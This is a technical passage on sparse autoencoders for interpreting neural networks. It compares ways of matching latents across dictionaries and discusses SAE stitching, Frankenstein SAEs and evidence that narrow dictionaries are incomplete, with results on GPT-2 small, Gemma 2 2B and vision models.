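A standard SAE wouldn't learn either dictionary as described. The first construction requires a latent that rises in step with $z$ up to 2 and then drops to zero, which a ReLU latent can't do. In the second, a single latent along $g_1 + g_2$ would give the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty, $\sqrt{2}\,z$ instead of $2z$. The proof shows what the definitions permit, but only experiments can show how close trained SAEs come to these cases. A milder version of the first construction is realistic, though. If some other direction in the activation vector encodes the context, the encoder can use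 it to select which of two parallel latents fires, much as one base64 latent fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits.

Causal similarity depends on both directions and firing, and under strong assumptions the dependence is simple. When a latent's contribution is small, removing it changes the output by approximately $-f_i(x)\,J(x)\,d_i$. Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each coordinate of $x$. If the Jacobian is the same for every input, the linearised causal similarity factorises:

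$$s^{\text{lin}}_{ij} = \rho_{ij} \cdot \cos(J d_i,\; J d'_j)$$

The first factor measures how much the two latents fire together. The second is the cosine similarity between their directions after the later layers have transformed them. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, the similarity of the latents' effects can't exceed the first factor.

Decoder cosine does not determine how similar two latents' effects on the output are, because the later layers can change the angle between their directions. For example, if the output is the sum of two coordinates, latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular but have the same effect per unit of activation. Conversely, latents along (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a decoder cosine of 0.98, but if the later layers ignore the first coordinate, the two latents have opposite effects per unit of activation and their linearised causal similarity is $-\rho_{ij}$.

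Suppose the later layers pass on the two coordinates separately, scaling the first by $\kappa$ and leaving the second unchanged. The transformed cosine is then $(\kappa^2 - 0.01)/(\kappa^2 + 0.01)$, which is negative only if $\kappa < 0.1$. For the cosine to be negative, then, the model would have to be more than ten times as sensitive to the small difference between the two latents as to the large part they share.

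The weakest assumption here is that the Jacobian is constant. This is exactly true if the later layers amount to one linear map plus a constant, but attention and normalisation make a transformer's Jacobian vary with the input. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering, or deliberately pushing activations along some direction, had different effects on different inputs and sometimes moved the output the wrong way. For a varying Jacobian, Suvorikova and colleagues prove a weaker bound that replaces $\rho_{ij}$ with a co-activation score giving more weight to tokens where the model is more sensitive to the two latents. This weighted score can be higher than $\rho_{ij}$, so a low $\rho_{ij}$ no longer rules out similar effects.

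### What each score makes of a split

The scores differ most clearly when a latent splits. Suppose a latent in a small dictionary has activation $z$ and average squared activation $m = E[z^2]$. In a larger dictionary, $\nu$ latents replace it. All have the original's direction, each fires at strength $z$ on its own set of inputs, and each accounts for $m/\nu$ of the squared activation. The original and any one part are both active only on that part's inputs, so

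$$\rho = \frac{m/\nu}{\sqrt{m \cdot m/\nu}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu}}$$

| Number of equal parts | Co-activation with the original | Masked cosine | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |

If the parts are unequal, a part with a share $m_i/m$ of the original latent's squared activation has co-activation $\sqrt{m_i/m}$. It needs a share of at least 49% to reach 0.7, so at most two parts can qualify. Counting matches by co-activation at a threshold of 0.7 would make a latent that had split into three equal parts seem to have disappeared, even though all three match it perfectly by decoder or masked cosine.

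The high decoder cosine correctly identifies the family, and the low co-activation correctly shows that one member can't replace the whole. Under the factorisation, the causal similarity between the original and one of ten equal parts is also 0.32, because removing the part leaves 90% of the original's effect in place.

Co-activation also helps tell splitting from duplication, which decoder cosine can't do if the parts of a split latent all keep its direction. The parts of a clean split never fire together, so their co-activation with one another is 0, whereas copies that fire on the same inputs would have a co-activation near 1.

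### How often the scores disagree in trained SAEs

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of width 768 and 1,536 on GPT-2 small and found that decoder cosine closely tracked activation similarity. Among pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, it accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity (R² = 0.87). They cite this as support for using decoder cosine in stitching, since it takes less compute.

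This figure comes from only one pair of SAEs. The pair is favourable because the wider dictionary is only twice the size of the narrower one, which leaves little room for latents to split many ways. The figure also covers only pairs of latents whose directions already agree fairly well.

Suvorikova and colleagues found a much larger gap on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. They trained five SAEs of width 64 with different seeds and counted the latents whose nearest neighbour had a similarity of 0.7 or above. The share was 1.1% by decoder cosine, which is less than one latent per dictionary, but by co-activation it was 29% on stories about family and 31% on stories about animals.

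Part of this gap comes from how often the latents fire. These TopK SAEs activate 16 of 64 latents on every token, so an average latent fires on a quarter of tokens, and unrelated latents can have sizeable co-activation by chance. After one-to-one matching, the mean co-activation was 0.57, while the mean Pearson correlation, which removes the chance component, was about 0.48. The two studies also don't contradict each other, because the mean decoder cosine between nearest neighbours in the TinyStories SAEs was 0.435, which puts a typical pair below the range in which Leask and colleagues found agreement.

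Unlike these two comparisons, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) directly measures effects on the output, using two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs with different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each, and paired every sampled latent with its partner in each of the other four SAEs by Hungarian matching on decoder cosine, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed each latent and, separately, its partner, and compared the two changes in the model's output across 500 images. A pair passes if the squared difference between the changes is at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Under the definition above, a passing pair needs a causal similarity of at least $\sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$.

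Li calls a match strong if the decoder cosine and the encoder cosine both exceed 0.7. Only strong matches passed:

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches | Strong matches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 (41%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 (21%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half the width | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 (11%) |

None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained latents, either. So the pairs that passed without these changes reflect real correspondence. But a threshold of 0.7 on both cosines still accepts many pairs in which removing one latent has a noticeably different effect from removing the other.

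Li also measured the same error at the layer where the SAE sits, before the later layers have acted. There it depends on three numbers:

$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the uncentred co-activation, and $r$ the size of the partner's activations relative to the first latent's. (This $r$ isn't the Pearson correlation.) Even with the most favourable $r$, an error of 0.25 or less requires $c\,\rho \ge 0.87$. A decoder cosine of 0.7 can't meet this however well the latents fire together. For a clean split into $\nu$ equal parts, the error between the original and one part is $1 - 1/\nu$, so even a two-way split fails, with an error of 0.5.

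This calculation predicts the outcome at the output well. A rule requiring a layer error of 0.25 or less mispredicted 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based only on the decoder and encoder cosines mispredicted 57 to 86. Li added the layer rule after seeing the first results, but it still made fewer errors than the cosine rule on a second sample of latents. The later layers therefore seldom turn agreement into disagreement, at least for pairs selected by direction. One exception persisted on new images, with a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. Li's design provides little evidence about perpendicular latents with matching effects, because Hungarian matching on decoder cosine isn't meant to pair them.

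If splitting explained most of the failures, several latents from the second SAE should together reproduce the effect of one latent from the first. Li tested this by adding up to eight latents one at a time and by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents. The fitted sum did slightly better than the single partner, with 345 passes against 304 at DINOv2 layer 6. It passed for at most 11 of the pairs without a strong match in any setting. Most of the latents without a good partner were therefore not just split among several latents in the other dictionary.

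### Dividing a latent's weight among counterparts

Suvorikova and colleagues' transport plan can use co-activations in place of decoder cosines. As before, a latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, or energy. Write $a_i$ for these weights in the first SAE and $b_j$ for those in the second. The plan $P$ is a table in which $P_{ij}$ is the weight that latent $i$ sends to latent $j$. Every latent must send and receive exactly its own weight, so row $i$ sums to $a_i$ and column $j$ to $b_j$. Among all such tables, the plan is the one that minimises

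$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(2 - 2\rho_{ij}) \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

The first sum is the total discrepancy between the two dictionaries and ranges from 0 to 2. The second sum spreads the weight, and $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly. Because the discrepancy is a sum over pairs, we can trace it to the latents that cause it.

The discrepancy between two dictionaries can be high even when neither lacks anything. If their only difference is that one latent in the first is split into $\nu$ equal parts in the second, and that latent holds all the weight, the discrepancy is $2 - 2/\sqrt{\nu}$. This is 0.59 for two parts and 1.37 for ten, although both dictionaries reconstruct exactly the same thing.

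The plan can also express partial correspondence. In the TinyStories-1M SAEs, latent 21 of one dictionary and latent 13 of another both respond most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about family, 98.75% of latent 21's weight goes to latent 13, but this makes up only 54.76% of latent 13's weight, and the rest must come from other latents. The ratio of these percentages shows that latent 21 has about 55% as much energy as latent 13. This is consistent with latent 13 being broader, but latent 13 could also just fire more strongly. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that these fractions don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

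Weighting by energy matters a great deal because a few latents hold much of the energy. The researchers trained SAEs of width 3,072 and 6,144 on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, then ranked each SAE's latents by energy on separate text. The top 2 to 16 latents, out of thousands, held about half of the energy. They often fired on punctuation and function words, and accounted for 16–29% of the discrepancy between seeds. The lowest-ranked latents, which held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the discrepancy.

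Weak or rarely active latents therefore account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between seeds for their energy. A score that counts every latent equally mostly measures these latents. Weighting by energy gives much more influence to a dozen or so latents that fire almost everywhere. These frequent latents could look more reproducible than they are because they often co-activate by chance, so some of the contrast between them and the weak or rare latents may come from the choice of similarity score.

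### The evaluation text and the spreading term

Decoder cosines are fixed once training ends, but activation scores depend on the input text. For the five TinyStories-1M SAEs, the mean discrepancy at $\varepsilon = 0.30$ was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about family. The difference is small (2.6%), but it had the same sign for all 190 pairs when the researchers trained 20 SAEs. About 64% of it came from changes in the weights, since family stories activate a different mix of latents, and the rest came from changes in co-activation. In the three larger models, with ten seeds each at width 3,072, the confidence intervals for the difference all included zero.

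Rare text is a bigger danger. Suvorikova and colleagues simulated a case in which one document in 200 had a large effect on the scores. With samples of 64 documents, 145 of 200 samples included none of these documents, and the nominal 95% confidence bands contained the right values only 27.5% of the time. Latents that fire on unusual text pose the same problem, and a small evaluation set won't reveal it.

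The spreading term can also distort the results. Comparing an SAE with itself should leave every latent's weight in place and give a discrepancy of 0. In TinyStories-1M at $\varepsilon = 0.30$, only 69% of the weight stayed in place and the discrepancy was about 0.38. Between different SAEs at the same $\varepsilon$, each latent effectively spread its weight over 24 of the 64 possible counterparts, compared with about 6 at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and 3 at $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

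The results for the larger models use $\varepsilon = 0.10$. When the researchers compared each SAE with itself at that setting, 73–81% of the weight stayed on the same latent for GPT-2 small and TinyStories-33M, but only 28–29% did for Pythia-160M. If most of a latent's weight goes to other latents even when an exact copy is available, the plan can't reliably identify its counterpart in another SAE. The Pythia results, including their part in the finding about low-energy latents, are therefore less trustworthy than the others.

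A larger $\varepsilon$ can produce a difference between topics. For GPT-2 small at width 3,072, the family stories and the animal stories had nearly the same discrepancy at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ (a difference of −0.0003). At $\varepsilon = 0.60$, the difference was 0.0084, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

The plan also depends on the choice of similarity. Suppose one SAE has a general latent and a specific latent, and in another, the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. If similarity is measured by co-activation and there is no spreading term, the plan sends the absorbing latent the specific latent's weight and exactly the absorbed share of the general latent's weight. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which the specific and absorbing latents have opposite effects on the output. With causal similarity, the plan then moves as much of the specific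 latent's weight as possible to the remainder of the general latent, even though the two never fire together.

### Transport between contexts instead of latents

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) applies optimal transport within each comparison of two latents instead of across the whole dictionary. It represents each latent by the model's activation vectors at the tokens where the latent fires most strongly, and weights each vector by how strongly the latent fires there. The distance between two latents is the least work needed to move one weighted set of vectors onto the other. The method then matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, so several latents can share a counterpart.

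Cao and colleagues designed the method to compare latents from different layers of one model, where the decoder directions come from SAEs trained on different data. To put both latents in one space, they take the tokens on which the second latent fires and look up the activation vectors at those tokens in the first latent's layer. They report that the method matches latents more accurately than methods based on decoder directions, both between neighbouring layers and across many layers.

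The main difference from co-activation is that the two latents don't need to fire on the same tokens. Suppose one latent's top contexts are two activation vectors a distance of 1 apart, weighted 0.75 and 0.25. Another latent fires on two different tokens whose vectors nearly match the first two, but are weighted 0.5 and 0.5. Moving a weight of 0.25 across a distance of 1 turns one set into the other, so the latents are only about 0.25 apart, even though their co-activation is 0. This tolerance helps when two latents respond to the same kind of text but the sample contains different examples for each. It could also make the parts of a split latent look alike when they divide similar contexts between them and never fire together.

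## Adding and swapping latents between dictionaries of different sizes

Similarity scores can identify latents in a wide SAE that have no close counterpart in a narrower one, but they can't show whether the narrower SAE reconstructs inputs less accurately without them, because it may use a different mix of latents to reconstruct the same inputs. SAE stitching tests this by moving latents from one SAE into another and measuring how the reconstruction error changes. Bussmann and Leask first described the method in a 2024 blog post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and Leask and colleagues later used it as their main evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete.

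### The stitching operation

An SAE's reconstruction is a bias plus one contribution per latent, so a hybrid SAE can take some contributions from one dictionary and some from another. Let $A$ be the set of latents kept from the smaller SAE and $B$ the set taken from the larger one. The hybrid's reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \alpha\, b_{dec} + (1-\alpha)\, b'_{dec} + \sum_{i \in A} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in B} f'_j(x)\, d'_j, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

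Each latent keeps its own encoder, so in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs it fires on the same inputs and at the same strength as before. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, so stitching would need an extra rule. The weight $\alpha$ applies only to the two biases. It is 768/769 after adding one latent to a dictionary of 768, and 0.54 after adding 657. The exact weighting hardly matters, because the biases of SAEs trained at the same place in the model are almost identical. The lowest cosine similarity between any two was 0.997, and swapping them had a negligible effect on the error.

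SAE stitching resembles model stitching, in which researchers insert layers from one network into another and treat a small loss in performance as a sign that the networks have similar representations. Model stitching usually needs a learned map because each network has its own coordinates. For example, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) to carry an SAE's weights from one language model to another. SAE stitching needs no map because both SAEs reconstruct the same activation vectors. This makes the result easier to interpret, since a good score can't come from a flexible map that compensates for differences between the dictionaries.

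Take the activation vector (2, 1) and a small dictionary that contributes (2, 0). The possible changes have these effects:

| Change to the small dictionary | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Add a latent that contributes (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Add a latent that contributes (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 5 |
| Replace the original latent with that one | (2, 0) | 1 |

Adding a latent for the missing direction removes the error. Adding a duplicate latent makes the SAE reconstruct the same direction twice, and replacing the original with the duplicate has no effect.

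The general rule follows from expanding the square. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct. Ignoring the tiny change in bias, adding latent $j$, with a decoder direction of length 1, changes the squared error by

$$\|e - f'_j d'_j\|^2 - \|e\|^2 = f'^2_j - 2 f'_j\,(d'_j \cdot e)$$

On any one input, a new latent helps if the leftover error along its direction is more than half of what the latent contributes. In the example, the latent (0, 1) helps because it contributes 1 and the leftover error along its direction is also 1. The duplicate doesn't help, since it contributes 2 and there is no leftover error along its direction.

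Researchers can measure this change for one latent at a time, but not for every combination of latents. Leask and colleagues therefore classify each latent in the larger SAE by a proxy, its maximum cosine similarity to the smaller SAE's latents. They call a latent novel if its similarity is below a threshold and a reconstruction latent if it is above. After exploring the data, they set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

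Reconstruction latents tend to raise the error when added, so the researchers swap them in instead. For each group of latents connected by cosine similarities above the threshold, they must replace all the smaller SAE's latents with all the larger SAE's together. In GPT-2 small, for example, Bussmann and Leask found one weekday latent at width 768 that had split into latents for individual days at width 49,152. Replacing it with only the Monday latent would leave the other days without a latent. Some groups also contain a large-SAE latent linked to several small-SAE latents, which suggests that it combines them.

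### Results from single insertions

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8. (The residual stream is the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to.) Each SAE saw 300 million tokens, and all had the same sparsity coefficient:

| Width | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
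| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The most detailed results are for the two narrowest SAEs. Bussmann and Leask added each of the 1,536 latents to the SAE of width 768, one at a time, and recorded whether the MSE fell:

| Maximum cosine to the smaller SAE | MSE falls | MSE rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (novel) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
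| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

43% of the larger SAE's latents count as novel. The post's introduction gives a figure of about 35% without tying it to any pair of SAEs, so it may be a rough summary of several pairs or left over from an earlier count. For this pair, 43% is correct, because the four counts add up to 1,536 and a hybrid described later in the post has 1,425 latents, which is 768 plus 657.

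A low cosine is a good sign that adding a latent will help, since 96% of the novel latents lowered the error. But 32% of the reconstruction latents also lowered it, so a high cosine is much weaker evidence that a latent won't help. Defining novel latents as those that lower the error when added would raise their count from 657 to 909 (59%).

A simple case shows why the benefit of adding a latent is related to its cosine similarity with the smaller SAE's latents. Suppose the larger SAE's latent contributes exactly what the activation contains along its direction, and the smaller SAE can only approximate this contribution with one latent at cosine $c$. The best approximation misses a fraction $1-c^2$ of the contribution along the new latent's direction. Adding the latent reduces reconstruction error if this fraction is more than half, or equivalently if $c$ is below about 0.71.

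The smaller SAE might combine several latents to reconstruct a direction that none of them matches closely. For example, if it has three perpendicular latents, a direction equally close to all three has a cosine of only 0.58 with each. That direction counts as novel, but the smaller SAE can already reconstruct it exactly, so adding it would increase the error. The 29 novel latents that raised the error may include some like this.

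A latent with a close counterpart can still lower the error if that counterpart fires too weakly. The L1 penalty makes this likely because it shrinks activations. If two latents have the same direction and both fire at a share $s$ of the correct strength, the first leaves an error of $1-s$. Adding the second changes the error to $|1-2s|$, which is smaller when $s$ is below two thirds. Some of the 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the error might therefore have done so by compensating for weak activations, without capturing anything the smaller SAE had missed.

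When the researchers added all 657 novel latents together, the MSE of the smaller SAE fell by almost 10%.

Leask and colleagues illustrate what the smaller SAE lacks with a latent that fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts at width 768 respond to "suggest", "note" and "report" (cosine 0.35), to "surely" and "no doubt" (0.30), and to words about protection and security (0.30). They compared the MSE of both SAEs on inputs where the latent fires and inputs where it doesn't:

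| SAE | Latent inactive | Latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,536 | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |
| Width 768 | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |

Both SAEs do worse on inputs with "make sure", but the smaller SAE's error rises twice as much. The pattern is similar on average across all 657 novel latents.

This comparison selects inputs on which the larger SAE has a latent to use, so the larger SAE might have some advantage no matter which latent we chose. The same table for reconstruction latents would show how large that advantage is. The insertion test doesn't have this problem, because it measures the smaller SAE before and after a single change.

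### How much of the gap the novel latents close

The larger SAE's error is 0.50 lower than the smaller SAE's (2.72 − 2.22), a reduction of 18%. Adding the novel latents reduces the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, or a little under 0.27, which is only about half of the gap, so the swaps must account for the rest.

For the hybrid with all the novel latents added, we can combine the post's figures with the ones above:

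| SAE | Latents | L0 | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 768 | 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| With the novel latents added | 1,425 | about 53 | about 2.45 |
| Width 1,536 | 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |

Adding the novel latents increases the number of active latents per token (L0) by about 18. Moving from this hybrid to the larger SAE then reduces L0 by nearly 14 and lowers the error. Leask and colleagues interpolate between widths in the same order, adding the novel latents one by one and then swapping the connected groups. They repeat the process through widths of 768, 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288. L0 rises in the first phase and falls on average in the second, while reconstruction improves on average in both.

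That seems to conflict with the appendix of the same paper, which reports that swaps generally raise the MSE and almost always lower L0. The blog post also reports that most individual swaps raise the MSE. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, makes the strongest opposing claim, that the error decreases monotonically along the interpolation.

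These results can all be true. Most swaps can raise the error slightly while a few lower it a lot, so that the average swap helps. The starting point may matter as well. The appendix appears to measure swaps into the original small SAE, whereas the interpolation makes them after adding all the novel latents. By then the average swap has to help, since the error must still fall from about 2.45 to 2.22 if the process ends at the larger SAE. (Any small-SAE latents that belong to no group must also drop out along the way, and could account for some of that fall.)

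The toy example shows how the starting point can change the sign of a swap's effect. The activation is again (2, 1), but the small dictionary's only latent now contributes (2, 0.4) because it has absorbed some of the missing second direction. The larger dictionary has two latents, which contribute (2, 0) and (0, 1). The first is a reconstruction latent, with a cosine of 0.98 to the small dictionary's latent, and the second is a novel latent, with a cosine of 0.20.

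| Order | Error at the start | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the novel latent, then swap | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Swap, then add the novel latent | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0 |

The swap raises the error by 0.64 if it comes first, because it removes the small latent's rough substitute for the missing direction. Once the novel latent has been added, that substitute is redundant, so the swap lowers the error by 0.16. The novel latent itself reduces the error by 0.20 when added before the swap and by 1.00 when added after it. Because the order matters this much, the fact that adding novel latents first closes about half the gap between the GPT-2 SAEs doesn't mean that half of the gap is due to missing features and half to coarse ones.

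Narrow SAEs seem to learn mixed latents like this one. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data containing two features. The second feature appeared in 20% of the cases with the first and never without it. The latent's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first, because including a little of the second feature lowers the average reconstruction error. When the two features were independent, the latent did not include the second feature, and the decoder bias absorbed that feature's average instead. In GPT-2, the part of the bias that comes from absorbing features this way must be small compared with the whole, because the biases agree closely across widths.

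To look for mixing in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents, and trained for another 250 million tokens. They gave a copy of each SAE the same extra training without the new latents. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the decoder directions of latent $i$ in the two versions. Their measure is

$$h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\|P_{new}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{rand}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

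where $m$ is the original width, $P_{new}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new latents, and $P_{rand}$ projects onto one spanned by 64 random directions. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new latents have taken over, the difference should lie along the new latents and $h$ should be positive. On Gemma 2 2B, $h$ was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, and it was still above zero at 65,536.

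Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, though, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any drift in the old ones probably tend to point in the high-variance directions. The decline with width is therefore better evidence of mixing than the small positive value at 65,536.

### Frankenstein SAEs

Bussmann and Leask also combined latents from several widths into what they call Frankenstein SAEs. They started with the SAE of width 768 and worked through the larger ones in order of size. From each, they added every latent whose cosine similarity with every latent collected so far was below 0.7. Then they retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens, keeping the encoder directions fixed.

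A Frankenstein SAE with 40,214 latents had a lower MSE than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. Both took about the same total compute to train, because the seven SAEs that supplied the Frankenstein SAE's latents had 97,536 latents between them.

We can calculate from the sizes of these hybrids that 43% of latents passed the test at width 1,536, about 42% at the next three widths combined, and about 40% at the two after that. The share of new latents barely drops as the collection grows, though it should drop if SAEs were converging on a fixed set. However, some of these latents may be new because each SAE had a different random start, not because it was wider.

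The decoder must be retrained as the collection grows. Otherwise, adding latents from too many widths begins to degrade performance, because latents that pass the test can still overlap with cosines of up to 0.7. If two latents fire together, adding both changes the squared error by the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction of $2 f'_1 f'_2\,(d'_1 \cdot d'_2)$. Training adjusts latents within one SAE to account for this interaction, but latents from different SAEs weren't trained together, so two of them can each supply the same missing part of the reconstruction and together overshoot it.

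When a fixed set of latents is added, the order of insertion affects how much credit each one gets but not the final error. In a Frankenstein SAE, the order also determines which latents are included, because a latent added early excludes any later one that resembles it. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that choosing latents by their marginal benefit, given those already added, would probably give a better set.

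Retraining may also make the comparison with ordinary SAEs unfair. Before retraining, the smallest hybrid is worse than the SAE of width 1,536 on both measures, with an MSE of about 2.45 against 2.22 and an L0 of about 53 against 39.5. The post reports that the finished hybrids have a lower MSE than ordinary SAEs of comparable size, so retraining must account for much of their advantage. It could undo the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, if the decoder vectors are free to grow longer. Retraining the decoders of the ordinary SAEs in the same way would show how much of the advantage comes from the choice of latents.

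### The cost in active latents

The main objection to Frankenstein SAEs is that they use many more latents at once. The hybrid with 10,485 latents has an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for the ordinary SAE of width 12,288. Allowing more active latents, for example by training with a smaller sparsity coefficient, can lower the MSE of any SAE. A fair comparison would be between the hybrid's MSE and that of an ordinary SAE with the same L0.

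Bussmann and Leask accept that the higher L0 partly explains the lower error. The reply to this objection in the discussion under the post is that, although stitching may not be a good way to improve the trade-off between MSE and L0, a low L0 isn't a goal in itself. Researchers want sparse codes because they hope sparsity makes latents interpretable. The stitched latents fire on exactly the same examples as they did in the original sparse SAEs, so moving them shouldn't make them harder to interpret.

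Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, give this argument some support. They combined eight SAEs in two ways and compared each ensemble with a single wide SAE that had the same number of latents and a comparable L0. The first way averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained from different seeds. This is equivalent to pooling all their latents and dividing each activation by eight, so duplicates don't cause overshooting. The second, called boosting, trains each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. Gadgil and colleagues also used a language model to score how interpretable the latents were. For Gemma 2 2B the results were:

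| Dictionary | Variance explained | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Single wide SAE | 0.948 | 0.805 |
| Average of eight SAEs | 0.974 | 0.799 |
| Boosting with eight SAEs | 0.995 | 0.814 |

The ensembles' latents scored about as well as those of the individual SAEs they were built from, even though the combined L0 was much higher. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that total L0 isn't a reliable guide to interpretability in an ensemble. Boosting also explained more variance than the wide SAE on two smaller models, though averaging explained less.

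Boosting differs slightly from stitching because each later SAE takes the leftover error as input instead of the original activation. Some of boosting's advantage may come from this more powerful encoding rather than from a better set of latents.

The interpretability scores also resolve only part of the objection. They rate latents individually, but someone explaining what the model represents on a given token has to read all the active latents together. With 110 active latents, they have 2.5 times as many to read as with 44, even if each one is equally clear.

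### From lower error to incompleteness

Leask and colleagues infer from the novel latents that smaller SAEs are incomplete. The smaller SAE might have left out "make sure" because all its latents were needed for other features, or because the sparsity penalty for activating another latent outweighed the improvement in reconstruction. Training an SAE of width 768 with an L0 of about 53 would help separate these explanations. If its MSE also fell to about 2.45, much of the benefit of the novel latents could come from allowing more latents to be active at once.

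Comparing whole SAEs with the same L0 rules out greater activity as the cause of a lower error. The SAEs of widths 3,072 and 49,152 both have an L0 of 42.4, but the wider one's MSE is 36% lower. However, a wider SAE can reduce its error at the same L0 without learning any new features. It can use one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square", which leaves another active latent free to describe something else. Stitching is better for finding latents that add something specific, although it is worse at ruling out the effect of extra activity. The GPT-2 results include both kinds of evidence, from separate experiments.

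"Missing" here means that the narrowest SAE can't describe "make sure" with a few active latents. GPT-2 small's activation vectors have 768 coordinates, so if the SAE's 768 decoder directions are linearly independent, some combination of them can reproduce any activation exactly, provided that negative and dense coefficients are allowed. The lack of a sparse description is still a failure for a method meant to find sparse units, but it's less serious than if the information were absent from the dictionary's span.

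A lower reconstruction error may not improve the language model's predictions. Stitching measures the squared distance between activation vectors, and a latent can lower that distance along a direction that has no effect on later layers. Leask and colleagues measured the effect on prediction for the ordinary SAEs. Compared with setting the activations to zero, replacing them with reconstructions recovered 91.5% of the lost performance at width 768 and 94.2% at width 1,536. Reporting the same figure for the hybrid would show how much of the improvement between the two widths comes from the novel latents.

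A latent's novelty also doesn't have to come from the difference in width. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that only 30% of latents were shared between seeds in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. If adding latents from a second seed lowers the error of an SAE of the same width, the first SAE was missing something too. That would still be evidence of incompleteness, but we couldn't conclude that the larger SAE found its novel latents because it was larger.

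The evidence that the SAE of width 768 is incomplete seems fairly strong, meaning that it reconstructs some patterns poorly because it lacks latents for them. The insertion results, at 628 to 29, are too one-sided for chance to explain. The argument is weaker for wide SAEs, because the detailed counts come from a dictionary no wider than the activation vector it describes.

### Results on other models

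Bussmann and Leask report similar results for two SAEs on Pythia-410M, of widths 8,192 and 16,384. Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Gemma Scope SAEs, of widths 16,384 and 32,768, on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12. Latents with a maximum cosine below 0.4 tended to lower the MSE and those above it tended to raise it, and the researchers could again interpolate smoothly between the two SAEs. The lower crossover could mean that several latents in the smaller Gemma SAE often jointly reconstruct one direction, so a new latent can be redundant even when no single latent closely matches it. The difference in error between these SAEs is also smaller (1.72 versus 1.59, or 8% of the smaller SAE's error).

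There don't seem to be any published stitching experiments on larger models, or any independent replications since 2025. The closest follow-ups address related questions at about the same scale. Chanin and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and they retrain the SAE after adding latents, so they don't test whether a latent from one SAE works unchanged in another.

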